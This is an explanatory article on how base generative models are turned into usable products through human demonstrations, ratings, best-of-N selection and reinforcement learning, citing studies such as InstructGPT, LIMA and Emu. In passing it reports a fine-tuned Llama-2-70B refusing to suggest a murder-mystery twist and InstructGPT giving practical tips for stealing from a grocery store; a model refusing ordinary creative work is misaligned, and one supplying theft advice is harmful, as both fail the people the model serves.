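# Why generative AI output needs human review, and how human trainers and raters make models usable

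## What a generative model produces before people shape it

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, sound or code after training on a very large collection of existing examples. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on generative models of text, known as large language models. Developers make such a model in two phases. In pretraining, they train it only to imitate its examples, which produces a base model. Post-training is all the training that follows, and is meant to turn the base model into a usable product. *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers test base models for reasoning, makes the same division. It also describes a sub-stage called mid-training, in which some developers end pretraining with a smaller, more specialised set of texts.

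Most people only use post-trained models, not the base models underneath them. Developers have long relied on paid workers to help with post-training. Trainers write examples or tasks, raters judge outputs, and "annotator" can mean either. This practice has led to a common claim that raw output is so poor that people must curate it.

### Who makes the claim, and what it contains

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, told *The Atlantic* in 2023 that AI programs cannot determine whether a generated text resembles human writing. The magazine's reporter added that only a person can judge this. In the same article, the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni called targeted human feedback "the single most impactful change" behind the quality of current models.

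Some who agree have a commercial interest in human feedback. In *OpenAI's InstructGPT*, an article on a website of the data vendor Scale AI, Andresen (2022) claimed that human feedback gives better results with less data and at lower cost. Scale AI had supplied workers for the OpenAI project described in the article, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is more measured, describing human preference data as such a rich source that tuning models with it is hard to replace.

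These people do not all mean the same thing. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, alleged that OpenAI employed 40 people to clean up its model's answers by hand. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe 40 contractors with a different job: they wrote example answers and ranked outputs, and OpenAI trained the model on the results. Both jobs could pass for "human review", yet proof that one is necessary would be no proof for the other. The general claim therefore splits into three:

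1. A base model needs shaping before use.
2. People must do the shaping.
3. A person must check each finished output.

Someone can accept any one of these claims and deny the next. *PostTrainBench* (2026), for instance, has AI agents post-train base models. One agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, wrote its own training material for a medical test, including a question about several days of headaches and a suitable reply. The agent still shaped the base model, though no person wrote those examples.

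### Predicting the next token

A base model's output follows from its pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a text. A token is a chunk of text that may be a word, part of a word or a single character. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The software takes a passage from the training text and has the model give every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. It then computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 1.39 for a probability of 25%, 0.69 for 50% and zero for 100%. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, which usually number in the billions, so that the same passage would produce a slightly smaller penalty. The software repeats this over trillions of tokens.

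To generate text, the software feeds in a prompt, obtains the probabilities for the next token, draws one token according to them, appends it and starts again. The probability of a whole text is thus a product with one factor per token:

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A low penalty means only that the model's probabilities match what tends to follow similar text in the collection. The formula has no term for a request, for truth, or for what a reader wants.

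Many image generators learn in a similar way. Developers add random noise to existing pictures and train the model to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and subtracts the model's estimate in many small steps, usually guided by a caption.

### Why a question brings more questions

Ouyang and colleagues published outputs from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, beside outputs from InstructGPT, the same model after post-training. One prompt defined serendipity and ended with the instruction "Use the word in a sentence." GPT-3 returned three new definitions, including "Serendipity means to be happy with what you have", and repeated the instruction after each one. InstructGPT restated the original definition, then wrote a sentence about a woman who moves to a new city and stumbles on a good marketing job. The researchers chose this prompt and four others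 from a set of 15, but they did not select among the outputs.

GPT-3's reply makes sense as a prediction. On the web, a line like that prompt would fit naturally in a vocabulary worksheet, where one exercise follows another. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, similarly explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 continues a prompt as if it were text "on a random webpage". When asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments in French.

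Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of explanation in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* by editing the training data of Olmo-3-7B, whose developers publish its training texts. In one version of the mid-training texts, they replaced every "okay" with "chicken". In a second version, they also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," in short question-and-answer documents. They then gave each retrained model maths problems and fixed "Okay" as the start of its response. The first model solved 38.3% of the problems. The second wrote a new question instead of a solution, and its accuracy was 0.2%. The two training runs were otherwise identical, so the relabelled documents must have caused the change.

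A base model will also answer questions if its data contain enough answered ones. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 maths questions with no surrounding text, and another model judged whether each output answered the question or merely continued it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered every time, while DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba included question-and-answer pairs in the pretraining text.

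Recent models can still reproduce their training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents a run in which Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved a programming problem and then wrote out the next four problems of the same public test, with their solutions. It even reproduced a misspelling, "examble", from the original. The model kept writing because the researchers had switched off the signal that normally ends an output, but the content can only have come from the training data.

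### Three kinds of low quality

People who call raw output unusable may mean that it ignores the request, that it is false or harmful, or that its style is poor.

A response can have one of these faults without the others. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 for a shopping list from a recipe, it instead gave a plausible next step, which was to bake the dish uncovered at 350° for 20 to 25 minutes. Given a news article and asked who had announced the death of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, GPT-3 responded in the right format but named Chief Justice John Roberts, whereas the article named the Supreme Court. InstructGPT's reply about serendipity was relevant and correct but had a fault of style, because it included a definition as well as the sentence requested. Ouyang and colleagues also list long, hedging answers to simple questions among InstructGPT's remaining mistakes.

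Fixing one fault can make another worse. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, GPT-3 produced more questions, including how to get away with murder, instead of answering. InstructGPT gave a paragraph of practical tips. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to their decision to favour helpfulness in the training data. On tasks that required using only facts from a supplied text, GPT-3 made up information in 41% of its outputs and InstructGPT in 21%. InstructGPT also produced about a quarter less toxic output than GPT-3, but only when the prompt asked for respectful language.

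### Where falsehood and abuse come from

Part of the explanation is that models copy their training data. Web text contains errors, insults and conspiracy theories, and a model that imitates the web well will reproduce them, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic* observed of GPT-3 and similar models. Some of the copying is word for word. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) measured how often outputs share a run of at least 50 tokens with the training data. The rate for a model called Comma was 17.7% with no prompt and 0.9% with generic prompts. A second model's rate was only 1.9% with no prompt, so this varies widely between models.

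Cleaner data would not remove all the errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that pretraining leads to some false statements even when every training text is true. Their argument starts from an easier task than writing, which is to sort statements into valid and invalid. Any language model can serve as such a sorter: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The proof then ties the model's errors in writing to its errors in sorting:

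err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

err is the share of generated statements that are false, and err_sort is the sorter's error rate on an even mix of true statements and random false ones. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones. δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and it is usually small after pretraining.

Birthdays illustrate the formula. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and no pattern in language reveals the birthday of someone the data never mention. A model therefore can't reliably tell right dates from wrong ones, so it must also make many errors when it generates them. Kalai and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb: if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound does not apply to a model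 that always outputs "I don't know", but such a model would imitate human text very poorly.

### How raw a base model really is

A great deal of human judgement goes into a base model before any rater sees an output. Writers often describe pretraining as unsupervised, which is right in the narrow sense that nobody labels each example. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), for example, describes models as learning "in an unsupervised manner". Kalai and colleagues use the more exact term self-supervised, because the right answer at every step is simply the next token in the text. But people wrote most of that text, and developers decide which of it to use. According to Barolo, web pages gathered by the nonprofit Common Crawl make up 85.3% of Dolma, an openly published collection of three trillion tokens. Developers clean such pages and add sources that they trust more, such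 as books, academic papers, computer code and Wikipedia. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, a set of slides that goes with Lambert's textbook, laboratories gather and filter 10 to 20 times more data than they finally use.

Developers have also begun to add model-written lessons to the training data. The mid-training data of Olmo-3-7B include synthetic worked solutions, 83% of which open with "Okay". This helps to explain another result from Wang and colleagues. When they began each response with a paragraph break and "Okay", the base model's accuracy on a standard set of maths problems rose from 42% to 78% without further training. A version post-trained for reasoning scored 75%. They found no such opening for Llama-3.1-8B, so the effect depends on what a particular model has learned from its training data.

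Much of a finished model's ability is already in the base model. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that post-training "unlocks" this ability, with less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining. The helpful manner also comes partly from the base model. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) took the internal pattern that marks the assistant character in two post-trained models and strengthened it in the corresponding base models, which then tended to describe themselves as helpful kinds of people would. A programmer who knows how to set up a prompt can therefore get good work from a base model, but someone who simply types a question into a chat window cannot count on it. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model, produced gibberish when prompted in the format that chat products use, because models learn that format in post-training. Careful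 prompting helps, but it does not make a base model match a post-trained one. Raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and still 71% of the time when the researchers put worked examples in GPT-3's prompt.

### From base model to product

Post-training usually combines three kinds of training. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) sums them up as lessons in form, taste and judgment.

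The model learns the form of an answer by imitating demonstrations, which are example answers that people at first wrote by hand. It still trains by predicting the next token, but the penalty counts only errors in predicting the answer's tokens, not the request's.

A model learns taste from raters who compare two or more outputs for the same request and judge which is better. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to give any output a single score that predicts how much raters would like it. They then train the main model to produce outputs that score well, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

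In training with verifiable rewards, a program scores the model's output instead of a learned judge. The program might test the model's code or compare a result with a known answer. Developers vary the order and mix of training methods. Liu and colleagues studied an approach that skips demonstrations and trains a base model directly on verifiable rewards.

All three change the model itself. A developer can also leave the base model unchanged, generate many outputs for each request and keep only the best one.

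## Choosing the best of many raw outputs

Researchers call this method best-of-N, where N is the number of outputs generated for each request. The picker, which chooses among them, can be a person, a program or another model. Because the generating model does not change, the method helps show whether low quality means that the model cannot produce a good output or that it produces one too rarely.

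### The arithmetic of picking

Suppose that each output for a request has a probability p of being good, independently of the others. All N outputs are bad with probability (1 − p)^N, and so

P(at least one good output) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each output has a 10% chance of being good (p = 0.1), the chance that at least one of 16 outputs (N = 16) is good is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. Reaching 95% takes 29 outputs. Researchers use the same idea in a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

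The value of p depends on the request as well as the model. A model might succeed on 20% of tries for half of all requests and never for the other half. Its average is still 10%, but 16 tries now give a good output for only 49% of requests, and more tries can never raise that share above 50%.

The formula also assumes that the picker never makes mistakes. If the picker instead accepts 90% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones, again with p = 0.1, then out of 100 outputs the picker accepts 9 of the 10 good ones and 18 of the 90 bad ones. Of the 27 accepted outputs, 9 are good, or one in three. That is better than the 10% chance from a random draw but far below 81%. Drawing more outputs doesn't improve the odds for someone who keeps the first accepted one, because every accepted output has the same one-in-three chance of being good.

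A stricter picker would help a great deal. If it accepted 1% of bad outputs instead of 20%, 91% of the accepted outputs would be good. A better model would help too. With the original picker and p = 0.5, 82% of the accepted outputs would be good.

### How many raw images one trained image is worth

Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, tested these quantities on images. The paper compared a base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which generates images from text prompts, with a public version of the same model after reinforcement learning (RL) with a verifiable reward. The reward program came from GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether an image has the right objects, numbers, colours and positions. Bhatnagar defined the exchange rate as the number of base images that one RL image is worth.

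The test had 398 new prompts in GenEval's style: 258 put objects the reward program can recognize into harder combinations, and 140 asked for everyday objects it cannot recognize. Before generating any test image, Bhatnagar fixed the main choices in a time-stamped plan, including a budget of 16 images and a single primary test. The plan also specified the picker, an off-the-shelf vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) with 8 billion parameters. The software gave it one yes-or-no question about each image: does this show what the prompt describes?

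Two other programs judged the results, and an image counted as correct only if both passed it. One was a different vision-language model, which answered several smaller questions about each image. The other combined an object detector with GenEval's rules.

By that rule, one base image was correct for 41.2% of prompts and one RL image for 68.0%. Best-of-16 raised the base model to 58.8%, still 9.3 points behind (95% interval 5.7 to 12.8). Drawing 32 images instead of 16 added only 1.5 points. Much of the shortfall came from the picker, since the 16 images included a correct one for 75.6% of prompts. A perfect picker, given the judges' verdicts in advance, would have needed only 7.5 base images to match one RL image.

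Best-of-16 was behind by 9.6 points when scored by the detector alone, but ahead by 2.0 when scored by the vision-language judge alone. Bhatnagar therefore had three people label the images without knowing which model had made each one, and they gave 6,371 labels in all. In a first check, they found the picked base image correct for 70.4% of prompts and the RL image correct for 75.9%, a gap of 5.5 points. The gap was 6.5 points in a second check on new images. A picker with 38 billion parameters cut that to 2.3, although part of the improvement may be luck. In a third check, people judged the perfect picker's choices and then looked through up to eight base images themselves.

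These averages mix two very different groups of prompts. Seventy-nine of the prompts asked for a position, such as one object to the left of another. People judged the images, and the table gives the difference in percentage points between the picked base image and one RL image. A negative number means RL was better.

| Who picked among the base images | 319 prompts without a position | 79 prompts with a position |
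|---|---|---|
| 8-billion picker, 16 images, first check | +2.2 | −36.7 |
| 8-billion picker, 16 images, second check | +1.6 | −39.2 |
| 38-billion picker, 16 images | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| Perfect picker, 8 images | +0.3 | −48.1 |
| Perfect picker, 32 images | +4.1 | −40.5 |
| A person, 8 images | +10.0 | −40.5 |

For prompts without a position, a person found a correct image among the first three base images 76.2% of the time, while a single RL image was correct 75.9% of the time. For prompts with a position, a person found a correct image among eight base images only 51.9% of the time, while a single RL image was correct 92.4% of the time. The last row is weaker evidence than the others because one person went through each prompt's base images in sequence, which may favour the base model. But the difference between the two kinds of prompt appears regardless of who picks the images.

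The human labels also show how each automatic judge went wrong. The detector judge measured a gap of 10.8 points on the images from the first check, compared with the 5.5 points that people saw. It passed 89.7% of the correct RL images but only 78.9% of the correct base images. Most of this difference came from prompts about colour, where the judge uses the same colour classifier as the RL model's training reward.

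The vision-language judge scored the base model 0.5 points higher than the RL model. It passed 34.7% of the wrong base images but only 18.8% of the wrong RL images. A similar model had already picked each of those base images over 15 others, so the wrong ones tended to have errors that such models miss. Selection can therefore make a judge less reliable than it was on random images. Bhatnagar recommends checking selected images by hand.

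RL saves computing time overall only if the model is used for many prompts. Either model takes 1.75 seconds to generate an image on an Nvidia A100 chip, while best-of-16 takes 28.7 seconds per prompt, including the picker. RL therefore saves about 27 seconds per prompt, and it takes about 134,000 prompts to make up for every 1,000 chip-hours of training. The RL model in the study needed about 2,000 chip-hours, so it would break even after about 267,000 prompts. Bhatnagar estimates that a newer training method would lower that to about 36,000. Someone who wants a few hundred pictures would do better to generate several images per prompt and choose the best.

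### Better sampling from text models

With text, the picker can be the base model's own probabilities. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, started from the idea that RL mostly concentrates a model on outputs that it already rates as likely. If so, a sampling method might do the same without training. They aimed to draw from what they call the power distribution:

π(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(x′)^α

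Here p(x) is the base model's probability for a whole output x, and the sum runs over all possible outputs. Karan and Du set α to 4 for reasoning tasks, so an output that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

Low temperature takes less compute than sampling from the power distribution, but it sharpens the choice of each token separately, so it can favour a different opening. Suppose that one opening leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and another leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, low temperature squares the total probability of each opening and favours the second, because 0.6² = 0.36 is greater than 0.4² = 0.16. The power distribution squares the probability of each complete answer before adding the results. It favours the first opening, which leads to the most likely answer, because 0.16 is greater than 3 × 0.2² = 0.12.

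Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible outputs, so Karan and Du used Metropolis–Hastings, a statistical method that needs only the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs. The software generates a block of 192 tokens, picks a random point in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. It then uses a formula based on the two versions' probabilities to choose between them, usually keeping the more likely version but sometimes the less likely one. After ten attempts, it moves on to the next block. On maths problems, the procedure generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

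Karan and Du compared it with GRPO, a common RL method that draws a group of outputs for each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They tested competition maths (MATH500), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Each score is the percentage of problems answered correctly, with one final answer per problem.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | RL |
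|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, science | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |

Power sampling came within four points of RL on maths and beat it on programming, without a reward or human judgement of the outputs. However, low temperature alone accounted for 19 of the 25 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on maths. The programming comparison favours sampling because the RL models were trained only on maths. With a third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, power sampling beat RL by 60 points on programming, but RL had lowered that model's score.

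Later work made the method more efficient. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) looked ahead at possible continuations instead of rewriting repeatedly, and matched or exceeded the original scores. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrated the rewriting on places where the model was uncertain, and its method ran up to 12.6 times faster.

Other researchers doubt that the power distribution is what matters. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that the samplers do not reach it with realistic amounts of computing. Instead, the samplers keep the most likely candidates and discard the rest. A simple version of best-of-N, which kept and copied the 4 most likely of 16 partial outputs every 64 tokens, did nearly as well. It scored 70.0% on maths with Qwen2.5-7B, against 70.6% for a sampler called Power-SMC.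 When Talwar and colleagues trained the same base model to match the power distribution more closely, its outputs became very short, since each added token can lower a text's probability.

*Power-SMC* (2026) introduced that sampler and reports that it beat best-of-64 in all six comparisons. The two results are compatible because *Power-SMC* ranked finished outputs by total probability, which also did poorly in Talwar and colleagues' maths test. Ranking by average probability per token, or selecting during generation, worked better there.

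A bigger problem is that likely answers are not always right. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried power sampling with Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME, a much harder maths competition. It scored 9.6% on the 2024 problems, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling and 23.1% for RL. On the 2025 problems it scored 13.8%, but taking the most likely token at every step scored 13.3%. Voting among several outputs does not remove the risk either. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) notes that repeated outputs can settle on the same wrong answer.

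### Does reinforcement learning reach new answers?

If sampling from the base model could recover everything that RL adds, RL would only make good answers more frequent. Much of the argument relies on a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues that RL models did better on the first try, but their base models overtook them once each model had hundreds of tries.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, reached a similar view with a different method. Yang compared 20 released RL models with their starting models on physics and maths, under fixed limits on answer length. Part of each gain came from finishing more answers before the limit, and part from being right more often once finished. Yang called the rest reach, meaning the RL model's success on problems that the starting model had finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the same measure with the models swapped. Reach added at most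 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, and just 3.5% held up on resampling or reading. But all 20 starting models had already learned to reason at length in earlier post-training, so the study doesn't directly test what RL adds to a raw base model.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a trade-off between first-try accuracy and success over many tries. It treats a model as a mixture of strategies whose probabilities must sum to one. Suppose strategy A solves 80% of problems, strategy B solves the other 20%, and the base model uses each half the time. The model solves 50% of problems on the first try and nearly 100% within 16 tries. If RL shifts the mixture to 90% A and 10% B, first-try accuracy rises to 74%. But each try at a problem that needs B now has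 only a 10% chance of success, so 16 tries solve only 81% of those problems, and the share of all problems solved within 16 tries falls to 96%.

Liu proves that every first-try gain comes with such a loss if each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can. But if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, RL can favour it without this loss. The proof also assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it doesn't cover cases where training creates a new one.

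Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, show why a new solution may be hard to find. In their simplified model, RL works efficiently when the base model already has a reasonable chance of producing the right answer. Otherwise, the number of attempts needed can grow exponentially with the answer's length. If an answer has 20 tokens with 10 options each, random guessing succeeds on average once in 10^20 tries. A reward that checks each token in turn avoids this exponential growth because the model can learn from partly correct answers.

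Bhatnagar's image results are part of the evidence on the other side. With up to 128 tries per prompt, the RL model solved 20 prompts that the base model did not, and the base model solved 3 that the RL model did not. Bhatnagar then gave the base model 1,024 tries on those 20, and it solved 10. Most of the remaining 10 combined a position with unusual colours, such as "a green laptop left of a pink pizza".

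Zhang and colleagues looked for the token choices that account for an RL model's advantage over its base model. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base and its RL version side by side on 120 AIME problems. They used the RL model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, and the base model generated the rest. The RL model's tokens made up only about 4% of the text but recovered 90.5% of its gain in first-try accuracy over the base model. Starting with "Alright" alone recovered 35% of the gain, much as "Okay" had helped the base model in the earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues.

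With 256 tries per problem, this hybrid solved 67.5%, compared with 61.6% for the base model and 61.4% for the RL model. The RL model had therefore learned something useful that its own pass@k score did not show. The hybrid's lead over the base model could still be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that RL created solutions the base model could never produce.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the answer depends on what the base model can already do. Qu cites a controlled experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which a model first learned separate operations, f and g, and then learned through RL to combine them as f(g(x)), a combination absent from its earlier training. In Qu's own tests on three small models, RL failed when a model knew the parts but never happened to produce a complete solution during training. RL succeeded once the model had been given a modest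 number of worked examples.

The dispute is partly about what counts as an answer within the model's reach. Qu points out that no finite number of tries can distinguish an impossible answer from a very rare one. Many tries also make lucky successes more likely. On a question with four options, random guessing finds the right one at least once in 16 tries 99% of the time. The studies are consistent with each other if RL mostly makes existing solutions more frequent and sometimes builds new ones from skills the model already has. Someone who looks at only a few outputs would probably not see a solution that appears once in 700 tries, so for them, making it frequent has much the same effect as creating it.

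### When low quality is a problem of selection

A poor first output is weak evidence that a base model cannot do a task. On image prompts that did not specify a position, the base model matched RL without further training when it was given more tries and an ordinary program chose among the results. People were still needed to find out which automatic judge to trust.

Selection fails where good outputs are very rare, as with positions in images, or where the picker cannot recognise them, as with power sampling on hard maths. Training can help with both by raising p, which also leaves fewer bad outputs for the picker to choose by mistake. Selection still helped after training in Bhatnagar's study, where best-of-16 with the same picker raised the RL model's score from 68.0% to 77.8%.

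## Example answers written by people

Selecting good outputs doesn't change the model. The most direct way to make them more common is to train the model on example answers, called demonstrations. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For the early systems described here, people wrote the demonstrations or picked them from existing material. Developers now also take many from stronger models, according to *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026).

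### What trainers write

For InstructGPT, OpenAI's contractors at first wrote both the requests and the answers, because GPT-3 users seldom submitted plain instructions. Ouyang and colleagues asked them for three kinds of request: any task they could think of, an instruction with several worked examples, and requests based on uses customers had described when applying for access. After OpenAI released a first model trained on this material, its customers supplied more requests. The final training set had 12,725 requests, 11,295 from contractors and 1,430 from customers.

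Those totals overstate how much people wrote. A contractor might write one instruction to label the sentiment of tweets and include several labeled tweets. Software would then turn each tweet into a separate training example, with the other labeled tweets as context. Most answers were also short, with a median length of 18 tokens for contractors' requests and 39 for customers' requests.

Contractors had to work out what the user wanted and skip a request if the task was very unclear. They also had to consider the user's unstated wishes, such as an answer that was true and free of abuse. When these aims conflicted, OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness first, but it told raters in the final evaluation to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Ouyang and colleagues printed the instructions for the final evaluation. Under those instructions, an output should use clear language, avoid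 rambling, and answer the question the user meant to ask. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output should correct the premise instead of calling the matter unclear. In borderline cases, raters were to choose the output they would prefer to get from a customer assistant.

### What the training rewards

If x is the request and y₁, …, yₙ are the tokens of the demonstration, the penalty is

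L = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The sum includes only the answer's tokens. Suppose the request is for the capital of Australia, the trainer has written "Canberra", and the model gives that word a probability of 60%. The penalty is 0.51, and training pushes the probability up. "The capital is Canberra" would be just as correct, but its probability goes down because the probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one. If the trainer had written "Sydney", training would have made that answer more likely. The loss measures how closely the model matches the trainer's words, so it reflects truth and usefulness only to the extent that the trainer's answer is true and useful.

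Each demonstration normally ends with a marker that means the answer is over. By learning to produce this marker, the model learns to stop after answering, whereas a base model might go on to write another question.

Training on example answers takes little compute compared with pretraining. According to published figures compared by Türkoğlu (2026) in *Large Language Models*, supervised fine-tuning of the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, about 0.13% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. These figures don't include the contractors' pay.

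The loss only measures wording, so it is a poor guide to when to stop training. OpenAI trained its model on the same demonstrations 16 times. After the first pass, the model became worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, yet raters liked its outputs more as training continued. Ouyang and colleagues therefore chose the final version by its score from a reward model.

Raters preferred the SFT model to GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given the best prompt that two of the researchers could find after an hour of searching each. Training on comparisons then improved the model further.

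The demonstrations also produced a better model than far larger public collections did. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, but raters preferred the resulting models to the SFT model only 29.8% and 26.8% of the time, respectively. The kinds of tasks covered mattered more than the number of examples. The public collections favoured tasks that a program can easily score, such as classification, whereas 57% of customers' requests called for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

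### How few examples are enough

A year later, researchers at Meta and several universities cut the number of example answers to 1,000. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA, a Meta base model with 65 billion parameters, on these answers, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. They wrote 200 of the answers themselves and took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

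Zhou and colleagues used a lot of judgement to select examples with requests as varied as possible and answers that all sounded like the same assistant. They took top answers with a score of at least 10 from Stack Exchange, then removed any that were very short or long, used the first person or referred to other answers. They wrote their own answers in a uniform tone, and many of these acknowledged the question before answering it.

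Crowd workers compared LIMA's outputs with those of five other models on 300 new requests. They rated LIMA as good as or better than GPT-4 in 43% of cases, Google's Bard in 58%, and OpenAI's DaVinci003, which was trained with RLHF, in 65%. These figures include ties, so workers preferred GPT-4 in the other 57% of cases. LIMA also did better than a version of the same base model that Zhou and colleagues had fine-tuned on 52,000 model-written examples. They wrote most of the test requests themselves, with one group writing for training and another for testing. They acknowledge that the groups had talked beforehand and shared some assumptions, which may have made the test easier for LIMA.

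LIMA's training set originally had no conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in 10 test chats. Adding 30 sample conversations reduced the failures to 1 in 46 turns and raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%. The added conversations probably led the model to use what it had learned in pretraining, since 30 seem too few to teach it how people talk.

Meta found much the same with pictures. In *Emu*, Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator on 1.1 billion images and then fine-tuned it on 2,000 photographs. Automatic filters reduced billions of candidates to 200,000, using signals such as the number of likes. Trained annotators cut these to 20,000 by discarding mediocre pictures, and specialists in photography chose the final 2,000. The specialists followed guidelines on composition, lighting, colour and background, and considered whether each picture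 was among the best they had ever seen of its subject. People then wrote a caption for each chosen picture.

Five people judged each pair of images without seeing the prompt. On a public set of 1,600 prompts, they found the tuned model's image more appealing 82.9% of the time and the untuned model's 15.4%. On 2,100 prompts based on what real users ask for, the figures were 91.2% and 7.9%. The tuned images also matched their prompts better, perhaps because of the handwritten captions. During tuning, Dai and colleagues also changed a noise setting that encourages high contrast, so the photographs may not account for all of the improvement.

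They also varied the number of photographs and compared each version with SDXL, a leading rival:

| Photographs used for tuning | Emu more appealing than SDXL (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 24.8 |
| 100 | 60.3 |
| 1,000 | 63.2 |
| 2,000 | 67.0 |

The first 100 photographs therefore produced 84% of the total gain. Dai and colleagues suspect that the base model could already make beautiful images and that tuning only restricted it to them. After tuning, the model could still struggle with objects it had not learned well in pretraining.

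### Examples in the prompt instead of training

If demonstrations mostly bring out abilities the model already has, putting a few in the prompt might be enough. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) with a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, which contained three examples and a short description of a helpful, honest assistant. The examples were responses to a question about renewable energy, a role-play prompt about a detective, and a request for the best way to torture a friend who had stolen money. The last response explained the ethical problem and offered constructive advice.

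They then gave the prompted base models and their fine-tuned counterparts 1,000 requests. GPT-4 scored the outputs from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including helpfulness and factual accuracy, and ChatGPT scored safety. The table gives the average scores.

| Base model | Base model with three examples | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.74 | 4.67 |

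Without examples, the two Llama models scored 2.90 and 3.33. The style of the examples mattered a great deal. Llama-2-7B reached only 3.18 with plainly written examples. The three examples that worked better restated the question, gave a detailed answer, often as a numbered list, and ended with a friendly summary.

Fine-tuning also made some answers worse. The prompted Mistral model correctly answered that Facebook had changed its corporate name, while the fine-tuned version answered that it had not. The fine-tuned version of Llama-2-70B refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

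These results are much better than OpenAI's with GPT-3, where even the best prompt lost to SFT. Lin and colleagues used newer base models and more carefully styled examples, but they also relied mainly on AI models as judges, while OpenAI used people. When they checked a sample of the AI judgements, people agreed with 87.8% of them. The prompted models remained weak at maths and programming, and Lin and colleagues do not recommend the method as a general replacement for fine-tuning.

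### Format or ability?

Zhou and colleagues proposed an explanation, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities come "almost entirely" from pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use when responding to users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to teach the format.

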